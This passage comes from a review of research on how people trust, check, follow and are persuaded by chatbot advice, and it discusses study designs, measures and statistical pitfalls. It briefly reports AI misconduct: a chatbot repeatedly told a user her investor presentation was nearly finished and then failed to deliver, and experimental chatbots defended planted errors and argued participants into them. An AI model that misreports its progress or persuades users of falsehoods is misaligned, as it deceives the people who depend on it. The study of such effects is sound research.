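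Even the traditional count can yield very different rates. The 22 cases are 73% of the chatbot's 30 wrong answers. The formula in the review's appendix divides only the 12 correct answers that Jonas gave up by all 60 disagreements, which gives 20%.

The appropriateness view seems best for measuring how the advice affected people, because it isolates the cases in which the advice could have changed the answer. But it discards 40 of Jonas's 100 answers, and a hospital or a regulator may reasonably care about every wrong final answer, including those people would have given without the advice. The dominance view keeps every case, but its labels are easy to misread because they differ so much from ordinary usage.

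The results of most of these experiments apply better to quizzes than to conversations. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the measures also classify advice as either right or wrong, and a person's response as either acceptance or rejection. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no fixed correct answer. A chatbot's reply to Marta might contain a dozen claims, and she might use five, misremember one and ask about another.

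### Copying, pasting and other traces

Researchers can study open conversation by recording how people handle a chatbot's text while they work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people recruited from two universities a chatbot built on GPT-4 and three kinds of task: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The team planted errors in the chatbot's answers, such as false admission prices, and instructed the chatbot to stand by the errors if a participant objected.

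For the summary and the trip, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The team split these logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar windows, and checked which groups came from participants with high or low scores.

Copying most clearly separated people with high over-reliance from those with low over-reliance. In the trip task, people with high over-reliance typically copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, compared with one to three times for those with low over-reliance. They often pasted whole paragraphs and didn't edit the result, while people with low over-reliance sometimes revised what they had pasted. In the other tasks, people with low over-reliance tended to read the instructions or the article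 carefully at the start, and to look at the chatbot's ranking once and then work alone. People with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot before nearly every choice.

The link between pasting and over-reliance is partly built into the study's design. A planted error survives when someone pastes it without editing, so unedited pasting is almost the same thing as the outcome being measured. Some of the pasting may also reflect obedience or haste, because the team told participants to use the chatbot, set the difficulty and the 15-minute limit so that they would need it, and warned that those who didn't take the experiment seriously might be paid less. Pasting is a mistake only if the text is wrong, and someone who pastes a correct paragraph after checking it elsewhere leaves much the same trace as someone who pastes it unread.

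The score for the survival task has a different flaw. It compares how accurately people ranked the items with and without the chatbot, so a participant who ranks badly on her own can follow the chatbot completely without appearing to over-rely on it, because she had little accuracy to lose.

Nine participants in the survival task paused for a long time and then typed a question to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?". Surprisingly, they belonged to the high over-reliance group. They took their doubts to the chatbot whose advice had caused them, and one explained that he had discussed his disagreement with it and that "it convinced me". Nine people are too few to show how common this is, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to predict over-reliance from such behavior.

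### Questions and challenges in real chats

Laboratory participants know they are being watched, and they work on tasks that aren't their own. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied conversations that people had for their own purposes. They took 489,283 pairs, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from one collection of chats that users had shared publicly and another of chats that users had agreed to give to researchers.

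A language model sorted the users' messages. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?". "Challenging" meant disputing the answer or proposing a different one, and "accepting" meant carrying on without doing either. About a quarter of the pairs fitted none of these categories, for instance because the answer contained nothing to check. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 pairs.

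This scrutiny varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, Biswas and Lin found that users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a technical problem or a request for information were more than twice as likely to fall into that tenth as those that began with a writing task. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this difference reflects differences between conversations, such as when a user keeps objecting because fixes for a software fault keep failing.

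By contrast, the researchers could predict little about what users would do next from the wording of the chatbot's answers. Users checked hedged answers slightly more often than unhedged ones. Software flagged about 32% of answers as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, although a check by hand suggested that this was too many. Only 1.3% of answers included a web address, so users who wanted to see the evidence usually had to ask for it or search for it themselves.

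The 28.7% figure is an imperfect measure of the share of answers that people distrusted. It misses some distrust because "accepting" includes users who silently doubted an answer or looked it up in another window, since the logs don't record searches or clicks. The analysis also only covers answers that were followed by another message from the user, so it leaves out anyone who decided the chatbot was useless and closed the tab. But a user who asks "Are you sure?" and accepts a yes has shown some faith in the chatbot, much like the nine participants who argued about survival on the moon.

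The labels are also uncertain. A human coder agreed with the model on 89% of the messages it had labelled as checking and 92% of those it had labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many such messages the model had missed. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the chatbots' answers were correct, so the data can show how often people question chatbots but not whether the answers they question are wrong.

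### Staking money or delegating the choice

Researchers can also give people something to lose, as Vereschak and colleagues urge. Suppose Jonas will earn €10 if the answer to the next tenancy question is right. Before he sees the chatbot's answer, he chooses whether that answer or his own will count. His choice therefore reflects what he expects of the chatbot in general rather than how well it argued this time.

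If Jonas delegates, he presumably thinks that the chatbot is more likely to be right than he is, though he may have a poor opinion of both. The researcher can find out how much more likely he thinks it is by charging a fee to delegate. If Jonas would pay up to €2 for the chatbot's answer to count, and cares only about his average winnings, he must think that it is 20 percentage points more likely to be right than he is, because 20% of €10 is €2.

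Researchers can also measure trust by letting people bet on a chatbot's answer. For example, a participant receives €5 and may bet any part of it, doubling the amount he bets if the answer is right and losing it if not. Betting makes money on average if the chatbot is right more than half the time. But a cautious participant who thinks it is right 80% of the time may still bet only €1, so the amount depends on his attitude to risk as well as his trust. Offering him the same bet on a lottery with known odds would help to separate these two influences.

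Both methods suit open conversation because the researcher doesn't have to decide which sentence of a long exchange was "the advice". They still need a question with a correct answer, because the payout depends on it. People may also delegate or refuse for reasons other than trust, such as saving effort or preferring to decide for themselves. A €5 loss is small compared with an illegal rent increase, which is a reason to study what people do with advice about their own lives.

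### Advice in daily life

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They randomly assigned most participants to eight groups that discussed a personal matter involving health, careers or relationships, and the rest to a control group that discussed hobbies and interests. The team told participants to treat the advice with caution and contacted them again two to three weeks later. About 95% responded.

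Of the participants who discussed a personal matter with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who talked about hobbies but also received suggestions. Because participants were randomly assigned, the difference of 16 percentage points is fairly good evidence that people more often report following advice after a personal conversation. The difference doesn't measure trust in AI, since nobody in the study got advice from a friend or a leaflet for comparison.

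The team instructed the chatbot differently for each of the eight groups. Telling it to be more careful about safety, or to give more practical advice, made no clear difference to how many people followed its advice. Giving it personal details about the participant raised the share who did from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that advice fitted to someone's circumstances is easier to carry out. If so, better advice would explain the increase without any increase in trust.

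All these figures are self-reported. Participants may have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some had probably intended to do what the chatbot suggested anyway, so they followed its advice without relying on it. A conversation with many suggestions also offers more chances to follow one. Participants whose chats contained more advice were more likely to report following it, but the team didn't vary the amount of advice, so it can't say whether the amount was the cause.

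Luettgau and colleagues worry most that people seemed to follow important advice as readily as trivial advice. A language model rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and more than 60% of participants had followed even the advice with the highest stakes. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% had. The team takes this as a sign that people don't rely on advice less when more is at risk.

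The evidence for that reading is weak. Following important advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad, and the study made bad advice unlikely. A filter checked every message and replaced those it judged harmful. Reviewers later found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and none of these reached a participant. People who follow sound advice about serious problems may be acting sensibly. To show that they ignore the stakes, researchers would also have to vary the quality of the advice, which would be very hard to do when it concerns someone's health or marriage.

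When advice has no correct answer to check it against, another way to judge it is by its effect on well-being. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies, but two to three weeks later the groups didn't differ. Participants who said they had followed the advice had gained more in well-being than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Following any advice may help, or people with the energy to change something may both act on suggestions and feel better.

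### Moral advice

Some questions have no agreed answer. Suppose you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, and find that you could get $300 online. Researchers cannot score the reply as right or wrong, so over-reliance, RAIR and RSR are undefined. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas like this one in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* to study which features of the advice influence people. They distinguish between weighing the reasons an advisor gives and deferring, which means adopting a view because the advisor holds it. They consider deference harmless in physics, where few of us can check the claims, but worrying in ethics, where they think people should understand why something is right.

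In the first of three experiments, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas. Each came with four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, favoring either the selfish or the unselfish option. Participants then marked on a 100-point scale what should be done. Those who had read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who had read unselfish advice.

Half the participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT and half that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the philosopher as more reliable and, when he gave unselfish advice, as more trustworthy. The supposed source had no detectable effect on their answers, but the study's figures don't rule out a difference of up to 9 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

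The second experiment is more convincing. It used the judge-advisor design with 490 people, who answered a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. The chatbot gave half of them helpful advice and the rest absurd advice, such as "daily interpretive dance sessions" for someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants then saw sensible advice on the original dilemma, apparently from the same chatbot, and answered again.

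People who had used the absurd version of AdviceAI trusted it much less than people who had used the helpful version, and said they would be less willing to follow its advice, yet it influenced them at least as much. Selfish and unselfish advice pushed people's answers about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been helpful and 29 points apart when it had been absurd. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points more influence for the absurd version to 5 points less, so distrust of the chatbot can't have reduced its influence much. A researcher who inferred trust from these changed answers would have wrongly concluded that people trusted the absurd version at least as much as the helpful one.

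In a third experiment, Landes and colleagues tested whether participants were persuaded by good arguments, regardless of who made them. All 663 participants received selfish advice from a helpful AdviceAI. One group got the usual reasons for the advice. Another got only the recommendation, padded to the same length with a neutral summary of the dilemma. The last group got nonsensical reasons involving sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels.

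The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the one with nonsensical reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Giving good reasons was not detectably more effective than giving none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to a chatbot separately for each piece of advice, and that they defer unless something in it looks obviously wrong. They note that a team led by Sebastian Krügel independently found that adding a short justification to a chatbot's moral advice made no difference. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites the experiment as evidence that people don't adopt AI advice blindly. The experiment gives that claim some support, but the reasons that put people off were nonsense about squirrels, and few chatbots give reasons that bad.

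The evidence for deference is still weaker than it looks. Calculated from the study's averages, the shift in people's answers was roughly 10 points with good reasons and 7 with the bare recommendation, and a larger experiment might show that this difference is real. No group answered twice without advice, so part of the 7-point shift could have happened anyway. Participants may also have thought of the missing reasons themselves. Selling the laptop online obviously brings in an extra $100, and a recommendation may prompt people to give that more weight. A better test would use a dilemma in which the strongest reason is hard to think of. If a bare recommendation still worked as well as one that stated the reason, deference would be the more likely explanation.

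## Whether self-rated trust predicts what people do

Landes and colleagues found that people who had seen AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance trusted it less but followed its later advice just as much. A researcher who had only their trust ratings would have expected the chatbot to influence them less. Many researchers still use questionnaires as a stand-in for behaviour, because a few rating scales cost almost nothing, whereas recording what people do with advice takes a purpose-built experiment. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

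1. Trust guides reliance, so people who trust a system more tend to rely on it more.
2. People can report how much they trust the system.
3. Their ratings therefore forecast their reliance.

Trust ratings may not predict behavior well, even if people report their trust accurately and trust affects what they do. Trust may be one influence among many. Someone might also report their trust accurately on Monday, then face a decision on Friday that Monday's question didn't cover.

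Some researchers define trust by what people do. Raees and Papangelis describe a usage in which following a system's advice counts as "demonstrated trust". Under that definition, researchers can't test whether trust led people to follow the advice.

### Whether trust guides reliance

In research on automation, Lee and See argued that people's trust guides their reliance, especially when the automation is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for them to fully understand what the system is doing. Chatbots seem to meet this condition, since few users know how they arrive at their answers.

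In an early experiment published in *Ergonomics*, Muir and Moray studied operators who could leave a control task to automation or do it by hand. The operators used the automation when they trusted it, took over when they didn't, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. Muir and Moray suggested that trust ratings could help predict how people divide work between themselves and a machine.

Later results are much weaker. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed correlations between trust in automation and "dependence", their word for reliance. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trusted automation more didn't necessarily depend on it more. In the reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised both trust and dependence, but it raised trust ratings twice as fast. A company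 that made its product more reliable and tracked only trust ratings would therefore overestimate how much its customers' behaviour had changed.

Even where trust and reliance rise together, trust may not be the cause. People may rely more on a better system because they get better results with it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists the automation's accuracy, the task's difficulty and the person's earlier experience with the system as further influences on dependence, at least for automation that is always switched on.

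To show that trust itself affects reliance, an experiment would have to change people's trust and nothing else. The AdviceAI experiment came close, but it only covered moral dilemmas, so trust may still guide reliance elsewhere. Trust is plausibly one of several influences on reliance, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the main one.

### Ratings and advice on the same task

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) measured both ratings and behaviour. The researchers recruited US adults to match the population by age and gender, and analysed data from 410 of them. For each of 40 questions, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and could then switch. The attributed answers actually came from earlier participants and were right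 about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the participants' own. People switched in 58% of disagreements, and their accuracy hardly changed.

At the end, participants rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the countries task and in general. The task rating correlated at 0.58 with how often they had switched (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.64), and the general rating correlated at 0.41 (0.32 to 0.49).

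These correlations are substantial for psychology, but predictions based on them would often be wrong. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.58 would mean that about 70% of the people in the upper half for trust were also in the upper half for switching. The share would be about 63% with a correlation of 0.41 and 50% with no correlation.

People rated their trust after the task, so the correlations also don't show whether ratings predict later behaviour. Someone who has just switched to ChatGPT's answer fourteen times out of fifteen could infer from this that she trusts it, so part of the 0.58 correlation may reflect the influence of behaviour on ratings. Asking about trust first could avoid this, although the question might then make people more cautious.

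The results give some support to the premise that people can report their trust. Arbitrary ratings would be unlikely to match behaviour this closely, and the rating that named the task matched it more closely than the general one. Scharowski and colleagues also found that ratings differed sharply between a chatbot that gave correct answers and one that made obvious mistakes. People can apparently report large differences in trust, provided that the question specifies what they are trusting.

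Colombatto and colleagues mainly studied whether people who think of a chatbot as having a mind trust it more. Participants rated how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and how capable it was of 20 mental states, such as memory, reasoning, fear and happiness. Those who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT rated their general trust in it higher (a correlation of 0.25) but didn't follow its advice more. The correlation with switching was −0.10, with strong evidence against a positive correlation. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, while those who credited it with more feelings switched slightly less.

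If the team had used only the general trust rating, it would have concluded that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people more willing to follow its advice, which was false for these questions. A correlation of 0.41 between a rating and a behaviour does not prevent this mistake, because a third factor can still raise one and leave the other unchanged or slightly lower. Colombatto and colleagues point out that the pattern might differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where people may value an adviser with feelings.

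### Confidence and decisions about a flood barrier

Yazan and colleagues studied conversations with a chatbot rather than single answers. In their experiment about the fictional city with a flood problem, 407 people from the UK judged the experts' budget for a flood barrier before and after talking to an assistant built on GPT-5.4. The assistant used the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone, arguing that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It didn't tell participants what to decide, but ended its answers by encouraging them to re-evaluate the budget.

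The team varied only the presentation. Half the participants got a warm assistant, which praised their questions and used emojis, and half got a neutral one. Within each half, the assistant tailored its explanations to some participants by using analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Participants | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approval to rejection (all participants) | Switched from approval to rejection (those who first approved) |
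|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 102 | 11.5 points | 40% | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 103 | 4.4 points | 38% | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 102 | 4.0 points | 41% | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 100 | 8.2 points | 44% | 56% |

Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive by nearly 8 points on the 100-point confidence scale, though the confidence intervals for these differences extend down to about 1 point. Combining them restored most of the effect. The plain assistant had almost three times as much influence on confidence as the warm one but about the same influence on decisions, where the team could not detect any difference among the four groups.

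This may be partly because a small loss of confidence often doesn't change a yes-or-no decision. The two questions are also about different things, since someone can respect the experts' evaluation and still prefer to spend the money on schools.

After deciding, participants rated their trust on two scales. The team's "competent trust" scale has three statements about whether the assistant was unbiased, honest and "of integrity", so it is closer to what is called moral trust in other questionnaires. The "emotional trust" scale has statements about feeling secure, comfortable and content relying on the assistant for the decision.

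Competent trust was only a weak predictor of reliance (standardised coefficient 0.209, p = 0.040). If two people were alike on everything else in the statistical model, and one had competent trust one standard deviation higher, her tendency to reject the budget would be about 0.2 standard deviations stronger. For someone with a 57% chance of switching to rejection, one extra point of competent trust on the 7-point scale would raise that chance to about 64%. If there were no association, a coefficient at least this far from zero would turn up about 4% of the time, so the evidence for even this modest link isn't strong.

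Emotional trust had a coefficient of 0.114, which the team couldn't distinguish from zero. This is odd, because the statements used to measure it are directly about relying on the assistant for the decision. But the two kinds of trust had a correlation of about 0.77, so their separate contributions are hard to estimate. For someone one standard deviation higher on both, the tendency to reject the budget would be about 0.32 standard deviations stronger.

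For the change in confidence, competent trust had a coefficient of 0.196 and emotional trust had one of −0.200. People who rated the assistant higher on both therefore didn't lose any more confidence in the experts than people who rated it lower on both, and a single trust score would have shown almost no link with persuasion. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people discount a source that seems more warm than competent. Their explanation needs testing in a second experiment, because opposite coefficients can also arise by chance when two predictors overlap this much.

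Self-rated trust would also have wrongly predicted how some groups differed in reliance. Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on the assistant more. Agreeable participants trusted it more but relied on it less. Frequent chatbot users trusted it more but didn't detectably rely on it more.

The finding about knowledge of AI gives some reason to doubt that teaching people about chatbots will make them more careful. But Yazan and colleagues measured knowledge by asking people how familiar they were with terms such as "token" and "hallucination", and some may have overrated themselves. The team suggests that such people may also overrate their ability to judge the assistant's advice, or may use the advice strategically without thinking highly of its source, but it did not test either explanation.

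All four groups talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't show how many people would have changed their decision without one. Simple wavering probably doesn't explain most of the changes, because 57% of those who had first approved the budget switched, compared with 9.5% of those who had first rejected it. But being asked to decide again may have made some people suspect they had missed a problem with the budget. A leaflet with the same counterarguments might have worked just as well as the assistant.

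The team's conclusion that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert goes too far, because participants heard the experts first and the assistant last, and the experts had no chance to reply. The experiment shows that many people changed their decision after hearing a chatbot's unanswered objections, but not that they did so because the objections came from an AI.

### Following advice at one's own expense

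Participants in the flood-barrier experiment lost nothing by making a poor decision. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) tied rewards to the choices participants made with AI advice in an uncertain situation. They report that people tended to follow the advice even when it contradicted other information they had or their own judgement, which often left them and third parties worse off.

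Yazan and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more in that particular situation were more likely to rely on it. This supports using ratings to identify who will follow advice. But following the advice was often a mistake in this experiment, so a company that treated high trust ratings as a sign of success would have counted the people most likely to lose money as successes.

### Checking without distrust

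If trust governs behaviour, people who trust a chatbot more should check its answers less, as the operators in Muir and Moray's experiment did with their automation. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, about two-thirds of whom used chatbots daily. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Only 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers, while 67% agreed that they double-check before acting. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

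Pyae argues that checking has become a routine for these users, much like proofreading. One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot's answers when it had all the necessary data, but always checked them anyway. Most respondents said they always verified factual content, and about half said they always verified numbers. Checking would make sense for anyone who has learned that chatbots are usually right but sometimes invent references.

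The correlation of 0.01, however, depends heavily on five respondents who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, perhaps without reading them. When Pyae removed them, the correlation fell to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Someone who ticks "agree" throughout reports both trusting the chatbot and checking it, which can hide a tendency for trusting people to check less. Pyae treats the result as unchanged because the interval still includes zero, but an estimate that changes this much when five people are removed is weak evidence that trust and checking are unrelated.

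The survey also relies on self-reports for both trust and checking. People may exaggerate how often they check because it sounds responsible, and trusting users could be as likely to do this as wary ones. Most respondents were students, and three-quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering, fields in which people learn to test results. Pyae has shown that many people say they both trust chatbots and check them. To show that trust has no effect on checking, researchers would need a record of what people looked up.

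### Why ratings and behaviour can differ

Self-rated trust can correlate weakly with behavior even when the ratings are accurate and people act rationally, because the rating often covers far more than the decision does. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something that varies from case to case. A user might give a chatbot a high rating overall but ignore its advice on her town's rent caps, and the rating would still be an honest answer to the question.

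Differences in trust can also fail to affect behaviour when checking is very easy or very expensive. Suppose acting on a wrong answer would cost Marta €600, and checking would reveal any mistake. She thinks the chatbot has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a check is worth up to €60 to her. Her neighbour Jonas faces the same loss but thinks the chance is 30%, so a check is worth up to €180 to him. If they can find the answer on the tribunal's website in five minutes, both will look it up. If they need a lawyer who charges €400, neither will pay. They will behave differently only if a check costs between €60 and €180.

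This may be why Pyae found so little connection between trust and checking. Checking a chatbot's factual claim takes seconds, so even people who trust the chatbot may do it. People who have little trust in a chatbot can also act as if they trusted it completely when they have no alternative, as with Marta's midnight deadline.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error also lowers correlations. A person's rating depends partly on her mood or how she reads the question, and a single decision can depend on whether she is tired or in a hurry. The reliability of a measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from random error.

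A correlation is the covariance of two measures (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, they leave the covariance unchanged but make both sets of scores more spread out. With a reliability of 0.8, for example, the standard deviation of the true values is only √0.8 times that of the observed scores. The correlation therefore shrinks as follows:

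observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behaviour).

Suppose that trust and reliance have a true correlation of 0.6, that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and that a single decision has a reliability of only 0.4. A researcher would then observe

0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.34.

Even if the true correlation were 1, the researcher would observe only 0.57. Recording more decisions brings the observed correlation closer to the true one, because random errors tend to cancel out. Averaging fifteen equally reliable decisions would raise the reliability from 0.4 to 0.91, by the same formula as Cronbach's alpha, and the observed correlation from 0.34 to 0.51.

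This could explain part of the difference between the two main experiments. Participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study disagreed with the supposed ChatGPT about fifteen times on average, while those in the flood-barrier experiment made one decision that could show reliance.

The formula also applies to Pyae's survey. If each of the two single questions had a reliability of 0.5, which is a guess, the correlation of −0.12 would correspond to a true one of −0.24, and the lower end of the interval to −0.56. The data would then be compatible with anything from no link between trust and checking to a fairly strong one. Pyae acknowledges that noise tends to weaken correlations and claims only to have ruled out a moderate or larger link. Even this claim is too strong if the questions were that noisy.

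Defenders of questionnaires could blame any low correlation on noise, so they need to estimate the reliabilities rather than assume them. The formula can also fail when the errors are related. If people answer both questions in one sitting, for example, a good mood can raise both answers and inflate the correlation.

The true correlation is the relevant one for a theory of why people rely on chatbots. It doesn't help someone using a questionnaire to predict a particular decision, who has only the noisy rating. At an observed correlation of 0.34, about 61% of people in the upper half for trust would also be in the upper half for reliance, by the same bell-curve calculation as before. That may be enough to compare large groups, but it is a poor basis for deciding which users need a warning.

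### What ratings may still predict

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers some evidence that it is useful to know how much people trust an AI. In its experiments, people made a series of decisions with an AI's help, and the explanations they saw depended on their current trust. Explanations supporting the AI's answer reduced under-reliance when trust was low, and explanations against it reduced over-reliance when trust was high. This is what one would expect if people with low trust tend to reject good advice and people with high trust tend to accept bad advice. But an argument against the AI's answer might make anyone less likely to accept it, so the results support using trust levels only to the extent that the same explanations work less well when shown regardless of trust.

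Another defence is that general ratings should predict general behaviour. Marta's overall trust may be a poor predictor of one decision on rent but a better predictor of whether she still uses the chatbot next year, or how much she tells it about her life. Some findings fit this view. In the flood-barrier experiment, more frequent chatbot users had more trust of both kinds, with coefficients of about 0.25. In Pyae's survey, trust correlated with satisfaction at 0.50. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery raised both trust and people's inclination to use the model again.

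None of this shows that trust leads to continued use. Frequent use may build trust, satisfied people may give high ratings to everything, and people who intend to return may not do so. These studies also didn't measure whether trusting people disclose more, so they leave that part of the defence untested.

The interviews by Beacock and colleagues suggest that people may have other reasons to keep using chatbots. Rhonda, a business owner in the US, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to deliver, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots because she felt they had helped her with much larger problems, including leaving a religious cult. If she had rated the chatbot's dependability that evening, her rating would probably have predicted poorly whether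 she kept using chatbots.

That study included only daily users, so it couldn't show whether low trust drives other people away. To find out, researchers would have to measure trust among new users, including wary ones, and count their conversations over the following months.

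## Persuasion as a measured change of view

Persuasion researchers can avoid some of the problems with trust ratings because they can directly measure the outcome they care about. They ask people for their view on an issue, let them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. The hard part is working out how much of the change the conversation caused.

### Building the experiment

In another version of the experiment with 1,000 tenants, half again hear a chatbot argue for contesting Marta's rent increase, while the control group now talks to a chatbot about holidays. All the tenants now rate the idea of contesting the increase before and after the conversation.

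The holiday chat is an active control. Tenants who did nothing would also show how ratings drift, but they would have neither heard the arguments nor talked to a chatbot, so either could explain a difference between them and the treated group. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had an unusually clear reason to separate the two, because more than half of their 65 policy proposals were about chatbots, and ten minutes with a chatbot on any subject might change someone's opinion of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people in the US. About three-quarters discussed policy proposals with one of six language models, while the control group talked to the same models about travel.

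Other teams use weaker controls. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched a video unrelated to politics or looked at a blank page. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues asked control participants to write down their thoughts on political questions. The writing task accounts for the possibility that people become surer of a view by putting it into words, which one of the participants reported, but not for the experience of talking to a chatbot.

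Researchers can also leave out the control group and compare people they tried to persuade in opposite directions, as Landes and colleagues did with selfish and unselfish advice. In the group with the helpful chatbot, the gap was 24 points. This gap combines the effects of both kinds of advice, so one kind may have caused nearly all of it, and researchers can't tell which from the gap alone.

### From two ratings to an effect

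Suppose that the treated tenants go from an average of 50 to 62, and the control group from 50 to 52. The treated group rose by 12 points, but the control group suggests that 2 of these would have come anyway, so the persuasive effect is 10 percentage points. Researchers usually estimate it with a regression:

post = *a* + *b* × pre + *c* × treated.

Here "pre" and "post" are a person's first and second ratings, and "treated" is 1 for those who heard the case for contesting and 0 for the control group. The coefficient *c* is the persuasive effect. If *b* is 0.8, the control group gives 52 = *a* + 0.8 × 50, so *a* is 12, and the treated group gives 62 = 12 + 40 + *c*, so *c* is 10. For a tenant who starts at 30, the expected final rating is 36 after the holiday chat and 46 after the persuasive one.

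The value of *b* is below 1 because extreme answers tend to be partly due to chance. Someone who answers 95 will probably answer a little lower next time, and someone who answers 5 a little higher.

One reason to include the first rating, even with random assignment, is that the two groups start out only roughly equal. If the treated tenants had happened to start at 52, they would have finished at 63.6 on average, and a plain comparison of final ratings would put the effect at 11.6. The regression would still give 10, but subtracting each group's starting average would overcorrect, to 9.6, because part of the head start would have faded anyway.

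The bigger gain is in precision. Most of the spread in final ratings comes from differences that were there at the start, and the regression removes it. If first and second ratings correlate at *r*, the width of the confidence interval is multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). In the earlier example, with 500 tenants in each group, the interval extended 3.1 points to either side. A correlation of 0.8 reduces this to 1.9 points, which would otherwise require almost three times as many tenants. Real correlations can be even higher, such as the 0.94 between the control group's before and after ratings in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations.

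In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) added terms to this model and fitted it to nearly all their data on attitudes. The added terms account for the issue, the number of conversations a participant had already had, and lasting differences between persuaders and between participants. Each attitude rating is the average of three 0–100 items.

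To compare studies that used different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation. Here 10 / 25 gives a standardised effect of 0.4. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average treated tenant ends up more in favour of contesting than about 66% of the control group. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) needed this conversion because nine of its twelve estimates came from five-point scales, two from 101-point scales and one from a yes-or-no outcome.

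But the standardised effect also depends on who took part. Among tenants whose views vary more, with a standard deviation of 35, the same 10-point change gives an effect of only 0.29. Dividing instead by the residual standard deviation from the regression, which is 15 in this example, gives 0.67. Percentage points are easier to interpret when the scale runs from 0 to 100.

### Who moved

The average change of 10 points could mean that every tenant moved by 10, or that one in five moved by 50 while the rest stayed put. A 10-point move would change the side only of tenants who were already close to the middle, whereas a 50-point move would turn firm opponents into supporters.

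The spread of the final ratings can help show whether everybody moved equally or a few tenants moved a lot. Ignoring drift, the standard deviation stays at 25 if everybody moves equally. If one tenant in five moves by 50 points, regardless of where they started, it rises to √(25² + 50² × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 32. This test is unreliable, though, because a tenant who starts at 70 has no room to move 50 points. If all the movers started low, the spread could stay the same or shrink.

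Hewitt and colleagues found that the spread grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people discussed a policy with a chatbot. They couldn't clearly distinguish this growth from the change in the control group (p = 0.07).

They also report that individual participants' answers changed by an average of 0.94 points from before to after conversations about US politics, and by 1.30 points for questions about AI. These figures are not persuasive effects, because they average the size of each person's change regardless of its direction. If one person's answer moves from 5 to 6 and another's from 6 to 5, the average individual change is 1 point, even though the average view hasn't changed. People who had talked about travel would also have given somewhat different answers the second time.

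### Perceived persuasiveness

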